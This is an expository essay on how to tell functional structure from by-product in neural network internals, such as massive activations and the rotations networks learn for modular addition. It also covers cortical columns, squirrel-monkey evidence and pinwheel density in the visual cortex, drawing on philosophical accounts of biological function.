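# Telling functional structure from architectural artifact in network internals

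## What it means for a pattern inside a network to have a function

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program performs some task well. Researchers who look inside trained networks find repeatable patterns in the weights or in the values the network computes from them. For example, some units respond to only one kind of input, and a few coordinates can be far larger than all the rest. Some of these patterns contribute to the network's computation, while others exist because of how engineers built or trained the network. Neuroscientists have argued over the same distinction for decades, most persistently about the columns of similar cells in the cerebral cortex.

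Most large language models, the networks that predict the next piece of a text, produce a few internal values far larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, gave short sentences to Meta's model LLaMA2-7B and examined the roughly 40,000 values it holds at a middle stage of processing. The median magnitude was about 0.2, but up to four values were enormous, the largest around 2,000, or ten thousand times the median. These values always sat in the same two coordinates, on the first word of the text and on the first full stop or line break. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, still describe these "massive activations" as pervasive. Explaining where they come from would not settle whether anything depends on them, or vice versa.

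### Inside a network

Current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains two blocks, and each block adds its result to the vectors it received. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the rule as

*H*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*ᵢ + *F*ᵢ(norm(*H*ᵢ))

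Here *H*ᵢ holds the vectors that enter block *i*, *F*ᵢ is that block's computation, and "norm" rescales each vector to a standard length. The running sum *H* is the residual stream. In an attention block, each token takes in a weighted average of information from itself and the tokens before it, with weights that add up to one. The other kind, the feed-forward block, works on each token separately. An activation is a single value produced during these computations. Activations change with every input, while the network's learned weights stay fixed once training ends.

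Training starts from an initialization, a set of random weights determined by a random-number seed. An optimizer then improves these weights. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) describes the procedure for AlexNet, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. AlexNet assigns a probability to each category, the training program compares this output with the correct label, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the correct label more likely. The simplest update is *w* ← *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss (a measure of error) and η is the step size. Many optimizers also apply weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero. A training run is one complete training from one seed.

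Researchers test whether a trained network depends on some part by ablating it, which means silencing the part and measuring what changes. Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear. Average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, and the model lost its ability to predict ordinary text. Zeroing four median-sized activations did no damage. Fixing the massive activations at their average values also did no damage, so the model was relying on them as constants.

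### Where a regularity can come from

A regularity in a network can come from the task, the training data, the architecture (the network's fixed design), the initialization, the optimizer or the measurement tool. A toy problem shows three of these causes in one kind of network. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three small transformers from different seeds to add numbers modulo 53, as on a clock with 53 hours. Schiffman isolated the few directions in activation space that carried the computation, which Schiffman calls the core, and worked out how the activations there change when the input increases by one.

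All three networks used a set of rotations because the task was modular addition, and addition on a clock is rotation. The rotations differed between networks because many frequencies solve the problem equally well, and the random initialization determined which ones each network learned.

The number of rotations had another cause, weight decay. One rotation is enough, but under prolonged weight decay the networks approached 26, the maximum for this problem, and their cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after the networks had learned to generalise, the cores stayed compact. To see why, let αₖ be the strength of rotation *k* and ψₖ > 0 its contribution to the margin by which the right answer wins. Weight decay in effect minimises Σαₖ² while the network keeps Σαₖψₖ above some threshold. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of squares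 is smallest when every αₖ is proportional to ψₖ, so every rotation is active. For example, if two rotations are equally useful, using one at strength 1 gives a sum of squares of 1, while using both at strength ½ gives ½.

The architecture can make two regularities occur together. Massive activations tend to fall on the same tokens as attention sinks, which are tokens that draw much of the attention regardless of their meaning. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call this overlap "largely an architectural artifact" because the massive activations went away and the sinks remained when the normalization step was arranged differently. For training data, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite experiments in which the syntactic complexity of the training text determined whether a model learned hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts. Their example for the measuring tool is the sparse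 autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions, each of which researchers hope will match one concept. Autoencoders that start from different random weights can find different directions, so some of what a researcher sees through one may come from the autoencoder itself.

### Two senses of function

Philosophers of biology have debated for half a century what it means for a part to have a function, and two of their answers also apply to networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) traces the first mainly to Robert Cummins. On this view, a part's function is its causal role, meaning its contribution to some capacity of the whole system. The heart pumps blood and so contributes to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen, and an engine's pistons contribute to a car's capacity to carry people.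 The account is permissive, since a part can have a causal role in producing a disease. It also implies that a heart too damaged to circulate enough blood lacks the function, and so has not malfunctioned.

The second answer defines a thing's function by its history. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. This definition is too broad. Butlin repeats a counterexample from Christopher Boorse, in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, though poisoning repairers is hardly the leak's function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander instead defined a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the past. Hearts both pump and thump, as Elber-Dorozko points out in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*,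 but only the pumping helps explain why there are hearts. Similarly, holding up spectacles is not a function of noses, because it doesn't explain why there are noses.

According to Capraru's *Teleological functional explanations*, a part's causal role explains how a system comes to have its capacities, whereas its selected effect explains why the part exists. Many philosophers accept both notions of function and use them for different purposes.

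Research on network internals relies on the causal-role sense. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents its aim as linking components and activation patterns to specific capacities, such as translation or arithmetic, through interventions. In this sense, a functional structure is a regularity that the network's computation uses, so that changing it changes behaviour in the way its supposed role predicts. A change in behaviour alone does not identify the role. LLaMA2-7B's collapse after four values were zeroed shows that the model depended on them, but many hypotheses about their role predict a collapse. Fixing the values at their averages was more informative, because only some of those hypotheses predict that this will have no effect.

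### What "selected" could mean under gradient descent

Butlin argues that training can ground functions in the historical sense too, because it preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) similarly argues that a weight configuration gets its function from its role in minimising the loss during training, much as a biological trait gets its function from natural selection. This has a precedent in biology, where Justin Garson has extended the selected-effects theory to structures that outlast their alternatives within one lifetime, replacing differential reproduction with "differential retention".

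The analogy with evolution is loose. Natural selection works on a population of variants, while gradient descent changes a single network by adjusting each weight according to the current slope of the loss. "Selected" might mean that a structure arose through updates that lowered the loss by way of the structure's effects, or only that it persists because small changes to it would now raise the loss. A chance pattern in the initial weights could meet the second condition without the first if later layers came to rely on it. Engineers do something closer to selection among variants outside the training run, when they try several architectures and keep the best. Elber-Dorozko describes a well-known model of the visual system whose designers chose its architecture this way.

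Training can also favour structure that the task doesn't require. Once Schiffman's networks had learned modular addition, the task error was negligible and weight decay dominated the gradient. Training favoured rotations beyond the one a network needs to do the addition, so a selected-effects theorist might well grant them a function.

### Spandrels and exaptations

When builders set a dome on round arches, tapering triangular spaces called spandrels form between the arches. The spandrels in St Mark's Basilica in Venice are a by-product of its arches, though mosaics fill them so well that they can seem designed for the mosaics. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed the word for biological traits that arise as by-products of something else. They complained that biologists were too quick to explain every trait as an adaptation.

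Elber-Dorozko raises a related worry about neuroscientists who compare brains with networks trained on a single task. A scientist who has never seen a light bulb might notice its heat and model it as a radiator. The model would emit heat just as well and would correlate with the bulb, since both warm up when connected to electricity. But it would miss that the bulb produces heat through a mechanism for producing light.

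A by-product can still become useful. In 1982 Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word exaptation for a useful trait that selection did not originally favour for its current use. Feathers, for example, may first have spread because they helped in mating displays, then helped with warmth, and only later with flight. The term also covers traits that selection never favoured, such as a spandrel that later becomes useful. Traits can also lose a use, as happened with ostrich wings, which were inherited from ancestors that flew but no longer work for flight.

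### Origin against use

These cases suggest sorting regularities in networks separately by origin and by use. In the table, "set-up" means the architecture, initialization, optimizer and measuring tool.

| | The finished network uses it | The finished network does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| **The task explains its presence** | The rotations in a network that adds modulo 53 | A vestigial structure, which helped during training and has since become idle (compare the ostrich's wing) |
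| **The set-up explains its presence** | The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B (compare a feather taken over for flight) | A trace of the random initial weights in units that no later layer reads (compare a bare spandrel) |

An artifact is a regularity that results from the network's architecture, and a functional structure is one that the network uses in its computation. A regularity can be both. Current evidence suggests that massive activations are, since they depend on how engineers arrange attention and normalization, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues find that they work as "implicit parameters" of the model. Knowing that a regularity is an artifact is therefore not enough to determine whether it can be removed safely.

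The rows are less clearly separated than the columns. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that language models benefit from a constant term in attention, but the standard design has no explicit place for one, so models learn during training to build one from tokens that carry little meaning. If so, the pattern depends on both the task, which makes a constant term useful, and the architecture, which determines how the model implements it. Training data is also hard to separate from the task, because a language model's task is to predict a particular body of text.

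### Used and required

A trained network uses a structure if it depends on that structure, but a task requires the structure only if no network of similar quality can do the task without it. Ablation tests only whether the network uses the structure. Sun, Chen and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, with extra learned vectors that gave attention an explicit constant term. It performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations. They call these activations "indispensable", which is true of the trained LLaMA2-7B but not of language modelling in general. The retraining involved only a small model, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues have since also suppressed massive activations without worsening language-modelling performance.

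Finding the same structure in networks trained from different seeds gives some support to the claim that a task requires it, but cannot prove the claim, and one good counterexample refutes it. Much also depends on how one describes the structure. Schiffman trained three transformers to predict a random process with four states. Their weights had almost nothing in common, but each network contained a three-dimensional core that was enough for the task on its own, and without which accuracy fell to chance. The cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions from one network to the next, yet carried almost identical information, with correlations near 0.99. If this task requires anything, it requires the three-dimensional computation, not a particular direction in activation space.

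Redundancy complicates even the simpler notion of use. As Schiffman's modular-addition networks accumulated surplus rotations, the number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but the number that had to be removed to reduce performance to chance grew sharply. A researcher who ablated one rotation and saw no effect would be wrong to conclude that the network didn't use it.

If someone monitoring a model through its internals mistakes an artifact for a meaningful signal, their alarm may not respond to changes in what the model is doing. Someone editing a model runs the opposite risk of removing a pattern the model needs because it looks like an artifact. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that massive activations can make Google's Gemma-3 numerically unstable in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives engineers a reason to remove them, but simply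 deleting them from a finished model could wreck it.

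## Cortical columns: what differences between animals show

The cerebral cortex is a folded sheet of nerve cells about 2 mm thick, which anatomists divide into six layers. In many places, cells that lie above one another in different layers respond to similar stimuli. Neuroscientists call such a vertical group a column, and they still disagree about whether columns do anything for the animal. Ablation does little to settle the question because, as *Strategies for assembling columns and layers in the Drosophila visual system* explains, mutations that disrupt columns often cause other wiring defects, so a change in behaviour could come from either. Much of the argument has therefore relied on comparing animals that naturally have columns with animals that do not.

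### From Mountcastle's recordings to a building block

In the mid-1950s, the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered microelectrodes into the region of the cat's cortex that processes touch. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) describes how he classified each cell by the stimulus that made it fire, such as bending a hair, pressing the skin or rotating a joint. Cells along a path perpendicular to the surface usually responded to the same kind of stimulus on nearly the same spot of the body, but along a 45° path the spot shifted gradually. Mountcastle inferred that the cortex contains vertical columns no more than 0.5 mm wide. Under the microscope, however, stained tissue showed no borders where the responses changed. The idea met so much scepticism that his co-workers asked him to leave their names off the paper.

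David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel extended the idea to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. They discovered cells that respond to edges at a particular angle, and found that cells that respond to the same angle tend to lie in columns. They also found ocular dominance columns, patches of visual cortex whose cells respond mainly to one eye. Signals from the eyes reach the cortex through the lateral geniculate nucleus, where each layer serves only one eye. Hubel and Wiesel destroyed single layers of it in monkeys and stained the degenerating nerve endings in the cortex. The endings formed stripes 0.25 to 0.5 mm wide, which are the columns for one eye, with empty bands between them. In macaques, left-eye and right-eye columns alternate across most of the area and are clearest in layer 4C, where most of the input arrives.

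Hubel and Wiesel could map these columns in detail but did not know what they were for. One guess was that they served stereopsis, the perception of depth from small differences between the two eyes' images. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel grouped both kinds of column into a larger unit, the hypercolumn, which contains a full set of preferred angles and one column for each eye. They argued that a block of cortex two or three millimetres across contains all the machinery needed to analyse its part of the visual field.

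In 1978 Mountcastle generalised this, proposing that the whole cortex consists of columns that perform the same computation on different inputs. He could cite counts of about 110 cells in small cylinders of tissue throughout the cortex. Similar patterns in other areas and species made the proposal attractive. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives the example of "barrels" in rodents, clusters of cells in the touch area that each respond mainly to one whisker. In the platypus, cells that respond only to touch on the bill lie apart from cells that also respond to electrical signals. *Columnar connectome* (2019) still describes columns as the modular processing units of the cortex.

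### Horton and Adams's case against a function

Fifty years after Mountcastle's discovery, Horton and Adams (2005), in *The cortical column*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the column "may have no function". They object partly to how loosely the word is used. Mountcastle's column was a discrete structure that spanned all the layers and contained cells responsive to a single kind of stimulus. Later researchers used the word for any vertical cluster of cells with a shared preference, and also for places where nerve fibres from elsewhere end at regular intervals. In Hubel and Wiesel's recordings, the preferred angle changed in such small steps that they could not tell whether the columns had boundaries at all, and they conceded that the system might not be strictly columnar. Because the word has so many meanings, finding a function for one kind of column would not show that the others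 have one.

Horton and Adams then compared species. If columns support an ability, animals with columns should have more of that ability than animals without them. They found no visual ability that follows this pattern. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, repeat several of Horton and Adams's cases. Rats and squirrels have cells sharply tuned to particular angles but no orientation columns. Cats, raccoons and beavers have whiskers but no barrels, while guinea pigs have barrels but do not sweep their whiskers to explore. Some primates have ocular dominance columns, while others that see about as well lack them.

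But species differ in many other ways, and any of these could hide the effect of a missing column. Squirrel monkeys allow a closer comparison because their columns vary within a single species. Some have ocular dominance columns much like a macaque's, about 30% of those examined have none, and others have columns in only part of the visual cortex. Horton and Adams called such variation "a fatal blow" to the idea that ocular dominance columns serve a purpose. The animals with partial columns are especially interesting because the areas with and without columns share the same genes and upbringing. These areas serve different regions of the visual field, though, so a test would have to measure vision separately in each region.

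### Recordings from nine squirrel monkeys

Adams and Horton also looked for differences in single cells. In *Monocular Cells Without Ocular Dominance Columns* (2006), they recorded from cells outside layer 4C in the visual cortex of nine squirrel monkeys, then labelled layer 4C to see which animals had columns. The recorded cells were more likely than a macaque's to respond to either eye, whether or not the animal had columns.

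Adams and Horton also recorded within layer 4C in three squirrel monkeys without columns. There, 20% of the cells were monocular, meaning that they responded to only one eye, so a cell can be monocular without belonging to a column. But Hubel and Wiesel had found virtually every cell in this layer to be monocular in macaques, so the squirrel monkeys were mixing the two eyes' signals at an earlier stage than macaques do. The recordings therefore don't show whether a layer made up almost entirely of monocular cells needs columns, or whether squirrel monkeys with columns have a higher proportion of monocular cells.

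The columns also made no difference to another feature of the visual cortex, a regular array of patches rich in cytochrome oxidase, an enzyme that marks high metabolic activity. In macaques, each row of patches follows an ocular dominance column, and one class of input fibres brings the row signals from a single eye. In squirrel monkeys, the patches bore no spatial relation to the columns, and the same class of fibres brought them signals from both eyes. Any function the columns have in one species may therefore be absent in the other.

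Another study by Adams and Horton from the same year shows how easily variation between individuals can mislead. Earlier reports had suggested that strabismus, a misalignment of the eyes, causes squirrel monkeys to develop columns. Adams and Horton gave five monkeys strabismus at one week of age, and all five had well-developed columns. But some of the 16 normal animals had columns just as well developed, while others had none. Adams and Horton could not tell whether strabismus had any effect, because normal animals varied so much and there was no way to see how each monkey's cortex would have looked without it.

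### Does normal vision rule out a function?

The argument from squirrel monkeys is that their columns vary while their vision does not, so their vision does not require columns. The evidence that their columns vary is much better than the evidence that their vision does not. *The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2021) points out that the main evidence for stereopsis in this species comes from one monkey. Researchers showed it random-dot patterns in which depth is visible only by combining the two eyes' images, and its brain responses were consistent with seeing the depth. Nobody then examined its cortex for columns, so it may have had them. Squirrel monkeys also see fine detail about as well as humans do, but an animal can do that with one eye. Neither result compares monkeys that have columns with monkeys that lack them, and the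 two groups could differ in some ability that nobody measured.

Squirrel monkeys may also compensate for missing columns. Li and colleagues suggest that they may judge depth in an unusual way, for instance by combining the angle between their eyes with information about how well the two images match. In that case stereopsis would not require columns, but macaques could still use theirs. Even a perfect comparison of squirrel monkeys therefore could not establish that columns serve no purpose in other primates.

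The older staining methods may also have missed columns. Tracers injected into the eye and stains for cytochrome oxidase mainly reveal the endings of fibres from the lateral geniculate nucleus, not the activity of cortical cells. Li and colleagues used a more sensitive method based on genes that nerve cells switch on shortly after they fire. They silenced one eye in each of five squirrel monkeys by removing it or injecting a nerve toxin. To strengthen the signal, most of the animals then spent a night in darkness followed by an hour or two in the light. In an animal with columns, stripes of active cells should alternate with stripes of quieter ones.

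Layer 4C was uniform in all five monkeys. Other layers did contain patches of active cells, but these coincided with the cytochrome oxidase patches on both sides of the brain, which would not happen if the active cells marked a preference for one eye. The two toxin cases are weaker evidence because the lateral geniculate nucleus showed no sign of reduced activity in those monkeys. It did show reduced activity in the three monkeys with an eye removed.

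The study therefore supports the claim that some squirrel monkeys lack columns, though it did not reproduce the variation between animals. If 30% of squirrel monkeys lack columns, the chance that five unrelated animals would all lack them is about 1 in 400. Li and colleagues suspect that their monkeys were related.

Researchers using better methods have often found columns in other species where earlier researchers had reported none. According to Takahata (2024), in *Development of ocular dominance columns across rodents and other species*, this happened with owl monkeys, marmosets, and Long-Evans rats, a pigmented laboratory strain. Takahata counts squirrel monkeys and tree shrews as the only exceptions among the species surveyed, and tree shrews separate input from the two eyes by layer instead. Takahata also argues that columns probably help animals survive, since they occur in a strain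 close to wild rats. But the fact that columns are widespread is weak evidence for this, because a by-product of growth rules that mammals share would be just as widespread.

Mice were among the standard examples of animals without columns. In *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex*, Goltstein, Laubender and colleagues (2025) used fluorescence microscopy to record the activity of thousands of cells in each of nine mice. They gave each cell an index from −1 (responds only to the eye on the same side of the head) to +1 (responds only to the opposite eye). The average in layer 4 was 0.31, so the opposite eye dominated. But each mouse had a few small clusters where the average was about −0.07, and these clusters extended into the layers above and below.

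Some clusters will appear by chance in any scatter of cells, so Goltstein and colleagues shuffled the index values among the cells. The shuffled data contained no clusters as strong as the real ones. In a second test, they swapped values only between nearby cells, which preserves the broad division between cortex that serves both eyes and cortex that serves one. This test showed that the clusters came from the fine arrangement of the cells, not that division.

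These clusters may or may not be the same structure as a macaque's columns. They are small, irregular patches rather than stripes, and have no clear relation to the map of the visual field. An average index near zero could also mean that the clusters simply respond to both eyes, within a cortex that responds mostly to the opposite eye. The discovery still weakens any argument that relies on mice seeing without columns.

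### How columns could help, or be left over

Bush and Mainen (2015), in *Columnar Architecture Improves Noise Robustness in a Model Cortical Network*, proposed a benefit that ordinary measurements might miss. They simulated 20,164 cells, about as many as lie in layer 2/3 under one square millimetre of a cat's visual cortex. Each cell had preferred values for four features of a stimulus. In the columnar version of the model, two of these, one of them orientation, changed gradually across the sheet, and the other two were random. In the non-columnar version all four were random. The same rule connected the cells in both versions:

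*P*(connection) = (1 − *d*/600)(1 − *t*/1.1)

Here *d* is the distance between two cells in micrometres and *t* is the difference between their preferences. For two cells with identical preferences, the formula gives 0.9 at 60 micrometres and 0.2 at 480. Columns put similar cells close together, so both factors are large for the same pairs, and these cells form tight groups. The model also gave stronger connections to pairs with many neighbours in common, which strengthened the groups further. When noise disturbs some members of a group, input from the others helps restore the original pattern.

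Bush and Mainen measured how closely the network's response to a noisy stimulus matched its response to the same stimulus without noise. The columnar version did better at every orientation they tested. It came within 5% of its final performance in 30 milliseconds, while the other version took almost 150 milliseconds. Without noise, adding either kind of connection did not significantly change how well the network distinguished orientations. Single-cell recordings, or tests of vision under easy conditions, could therefore miss the advantage.

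This comparison is far better matched than any between animals, because Bush and Mainen changed only the layout and its consequences. But the result depends on the connection rule, which they took from experiments on rodents and assumed also holds in cats. A real cortex without columns might have longer connections between similar cells, which would make up for the scattered layout. The model shows that columns can help a network wired this way, but not that they do so in a living animal. Researchers could test Bush and Mainen's prediction that animals with and without columns will differ in how well they discriminate orientations.

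The opposing view is that columns are a by-product of development. *Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections are revealed in somato-sensory receptive field centroids* quotes Purves and colleagues, who called columnar patterns "an incidental consequence of the rules of synapse formation". Takahata describes one such rule, in which a synapse grows stronger when the cells on its two sides fire together and disappears when they do not. Inputs from the same eye tend to be active together, so a cell that already receives stronger input from one eye gradually loses its connections to the other. Columns would then form whether or not they benefited the animal. The rule cannot be acting on visual experience alone, because in rats the fibres serving the same-side eye already end in patches before the eyes open.

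Columns could also save wiring. Cells with similar responses tend to connect to each other, and placing them side by side shortens the connections, which saves space and energy. This layout would benefit the animal without changing what the cortex computes, so no test of vision would reveal the benefit. Evidence that columns do nothing for sight therefore doesn't prove that they are a by-product.

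### Retiring the concept

Haueis has argued that neuroscientists should stop using the concept of the column to identify a building block of the cortex, an anatomically distinct module that performs the same computation everywhere. Haueis and Margulies explain that this was the concept's central goal. Three problems have stood in the way for decades. First, columns lack clear boundaries. Mountcastle tried to solve this with the minicolumn, a much narrower band of cells that was supposed to have stronger connections within it than to its surroundings, but later work found that 90% of the synapses link to cells more than 100 micrometres away. Second, many areas are not organised in columns. In the primary auditory cortex, for example, maps of sound features often occupy only some of the layers. Third, columns vary between species and individuals.

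Haueis and Margulies argue that a concept should be retired when it persistently fails to serve its central goal. The failure must persist because every empirical concept has gaps that better methods may fill. The findings in rats and mice have eased the problem of variation for ocular dominance, but they don't make the boundaries of columns clearer or show that columns compute the same thing everywhere. Retiring the concept for this purpose does not mean that columns do not exist, and researchers can still use them to study development or to check whether a new imaging technique can detect a known pattern.

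A concept can be replaced only if researchers still consider its goal worth pursuing and the new concept avoids the problems that made the old one fail. Horton and Adams reject the goal and recommend describing the circuits of each area separately. Others have proposed the "canonical microcircuit", a standard pattern of connections between excitatory and inhibitory cells. It avoids two of those problems, because it needs no sharp boundaries and allows neighbouring cells to respond differently. Whether the same circuit occurs in all mammals is still unknown.

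### Comparing matched individuals

A better test of ocular dominance columns would measure depth perception in many animals of one species and then examine the cortex of each. Goltstein and colleagues suggest doing this with mice. Mice vary in how clearly their clusters stand out, and they use differences between the two eyes' images to judge distance.

Comparing animals that have columns with animals that lack them is not enough to show what columns do, because the animals may have other differences. Albino rats lack the ocular dominance columns that pigmented rats have, but albinism also changes the visual system in other ways. In albino mice, input from the same-side eye is only about 30% of that in pigmented mice, and in albino rats the two eyes' maps of the visual field do not line up in the cortex. If albino rats judged depth poorly, any of these differences could be the reason.

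The corresponding rule for artificial networks is to compare networks that differ in the structure but match in everything else. Researchers can come much closer to this than neuroscientists can, because they can train several networks with the same architecture, data and amount of training, changing only the random seed. If networks with and without the structure perform equally well on a sufficiently broad set of tests, the task does not require it. If those with the structure perform better, the structure may be the cause, or the same chance difference in training may have produced both the structure and the better performance.

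## Orientation pinwheels: what models and recordings show

Orientation maps allow a test that ocular dominance columns do not, because researchers can calculate what a random map would look like. In cats, ferrets, primates and several other mammals, cells in the primary visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle, and this preferred orientation changes smoothly across the cortical surface. All orientations meet at scattered points called pinwheels, arranged like the spokes of a wheel. The map repeats roughly every millimetre, but never exactly.

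Rodents and rabbits have orientation-selective cells but no orientation map. *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex* (Ibbotson and Jung, 2020) describes their layout as "salt-and-pepper", with cells of different preferences mixed at random. Even the grey squirrel has this layout, although it is active by day, sees fine detail, and has a visual cortex about as large and well differentiated as that of some animals with maps. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearby cells in mice have slightly more similar preferences than distant ones, but the clusters are tiny. An animal can therefore detect edges without an orientation map, though a map might still help with something else.

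### Pinwheel density across species

The column spacing, Λ, is the distance between neighbouring patches that prefer the same orientation. Pinwheel density is the average number of pinwheels in an area of Λ², so it does not depend on the size of the brain.

Kaschube, Schnabel and colleagues (2010), in *Universality in the Evolution of Orientation Columns in the Visual Cortex*, found nearly the same pinwheel density in ferrets, tree shrews and galagos (small nocturnal primates), whose lineages separated more than 65 million years ago. Reichl, Heide and colleagues (2012), in *Coordinated Optimization of Visual Cortical Maps (I)*, describe the average density as indistinguishable from π to within 2%. Schottdorf, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture of the Visual Cortex*, reanalysed the same recordings and added cats. Jung, Almasi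 and colleagues (2022), in *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial*, mapped pinwheels in the tammar wallaby, a small kangaroo.

| Animal | Pinwheels per Λ² | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Ferret | 3.14 | 3.06 to 3.23 (95% interval) |
| Ferret raised in the dark | 3.30 | 3.16 to 3.42 (95% interval) |
| Tree shrew | 3.08 | 2.99 to 3.16 (95% interval) |
| Galago | 3.12 | 2.93 to 3.27 (95% interval) |
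| Cat | 3.24 | 3.06 to 3.42 (95% interval) |
| Tammar wallaby | 2.62 | ± 0.40 (standard deviation, six animals) |

For cats, Jung and colleagues quote a pinwheel density of 3.09 from an earlier analysis, which lies within the interval in the table. All six wallabies, however, had densities below π, and their average is about three standard errors below it. Four of the six maps came from the part of the cortex that serves peripheral vision, where the patches form long bands with fewer pinwheels. The two maps of central vision had an average density of 2.81.

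The agreement between species means more if their maps evolved independently. Keil and Wolf (2011), in *Coverage, continuity, and visual cortical architecture*, argue that they did, because the last common ancestor of ferrets, tree shrews and primates probably had too little visual cortex for a map. The tenrec, a living mammal with a similarly small brain, has about 2 mm² of visual cortex, enough for at most five repeats of the map. Jung and colleagues think the common ancestor of marsupials and other mammals, which lived 160 million years ago, may already have had the genes needed for pinwheels, and that rodents and rabbits later lost the map. In that case, the similar densities could partly reflect shared inheritance.

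### How many pinwheels a random map has

A value so close to π looks like the mark of a special design, but a random map can have the same density. Kaschube, Schnabel and Wolf (2008), in *Self-Organization and the Selection of Pinwheel Density in Visual Cortical Development*, explain how researchers represent a map mathematically. They show the animal gratings at several orientations θₖ and record the activity *E*ₖ(*x*) that each one produces at each point *x* of the cortex. They then combine the recordings into one complex number per point:

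*z*(*x*) = Σₖ e^(2*i*θₖ) *E*ₖ(*x*)

The preferred orientation is half the angle of *z*, because rotating an edge by 180° leaves its orientation unchanged. No orientation is preferred at the centre of a pinwheel, so *z* = 0 there, and counting pinwheels means counting the zeros of *z*.

In the null model, the real part *u* and the imaginary part *v* are independent Gaussian random fields, with the same statistics at every place and in every direction. Each field can be pictured as a sum of many waves with random directions, heights and phases. A wave's wavenumber *k* is 2π divided by its wavelength. *Monochromaticity of Orientation Maps in V1 Implies Minimum Variance for Hypercolumn Size* (Afgoustidis, 2015) gives a three-step proof of the density of zeros in the combined field *u* + *iv*. The result is originally due to Wolf and Geisel and, for a single wavelength, to Berry and Dennis.

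1. Let *s*² be the variance of *u* and of *v*. The probability density for both to be zero at a given point is 1/(2π*s*²). To turn this into a number of zeros per unit area, the Kac–Rice formula multiplies it by the average of |*u*ₓ*v*ᵧ − *u*ᵧ*v*ₓ|, where the subscripts denote slopes in the two directions.

2. That expression is the area of a parallelogram whose sides are the gradients of *u* and *v*. Let *g*² be the variance of each slope. The first side has average length *g*√(π/2), and the height of the parallelogram above it averages *g*√(2/π). The average area is therefore *g*².

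3. The mean squared gradient of a random field is its variance times its mean squared wavenumber, ⟨*k*²⟩. Half of this belongs to each direction, so *g*² = *s*²⟨*k*²⟩/2.

Combining these gives

pinwheels per unit area = *g*²/(2π*s*²) = ⟨*k*²⟩/(4π)

If all the waves in a random map have the same wavelength *L*, then ⟨*k*²⟩ = 4π²/*L*², and the density is π/*L*², or exactly π pinwheels per squared column spacing.

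A wider spectrum with the same mean wavenumber has a higher pinwheel density, because the mean of *k*² equals the square of the mean of *k* plus the variance of *k*. For example, if half the power lies at 0.5 times the mean wavenumber and half at 1.5 times, ⟨*k*²⟩ rises by a quarter and the density becomes 3.93.

Any process that randomly combines waves of nearly equal length will produce a pinwheel density close to π, so a density of π is not evidence that the map has a function or that a special developmental process produced it.

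### Where real maps differ from random ones

Real maps contain a range of wavelengths, so a random map with the same spectrum should have more than π pinwheels per squared column spacing. Afgoustidis estimates from tree shrew data that the root-mean-square wavenumber is about 1.1 times the mean, which would give a density of about 3.8. This predicted density is uncertain, because Afgoustidis also puts the standard deviation of the spectrum at about 0.2 times the peak wavenumber, which would give only about 3.3. Both predictions are higher than the measured 3.08, and Afgoustidis concludes that mature maps are incompatible with Gaussian random fields.

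Other measurements support the same conclusion. Keil and Wolf report that the arrangement of pinwheels differs statistically from that in random maps with the same spatial correlations. One measure of arrangement is the distance from each pinwheel to its nearest neighbour, which averages 0.36 column spacings in the pooled data of Schottdorf and colleagues. The average is 0.53 to the nearest pinwheel whose orientations turn in the same direction and 0.40 to the nearest that turns the opposite way. Another measure is how much pinwheel density varies between small regions of the same map.

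Something other than chance must therefore shape the map. Its layout may come from the retina, which contains ON cells that respond to a bright spot and OFF cells that respond to a dark one. Suppose a cortical cell takes most of its input from one ON cell and a neighbouring OFF cell. It will respond best to an edge that runs between them, so the positions of cells in the retina would determine the orientation map. If the ON and OFF cells form two hexagonal grids at slightly different angles, the grids interfere like overlaid window screens, and the orientation map repeats at the scale of the interference pattern.

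Schottdorf and colleagues tested this wiring model against six measurements of the layout. Perfect hexagonal grids gave a pinwheel density of 2√3, or about 3.46. This barely exceeds the upper limit for cats, so density alone is a weak reason to reject the model. But perfect grids produce a map that repeats exactly, which no measured map does. Shifting the retinal cells at random broke the repetition but raised the density further, and no amount of disorder made the model match all six measurements. With the most realistic simulation of retinal cell positions, the map had no typical column spacing at all. Filtering the map to impose a spacing gave densities that matched those of Gaussian random maps. These were too high unless the spectrum was much narrower than in real animals.

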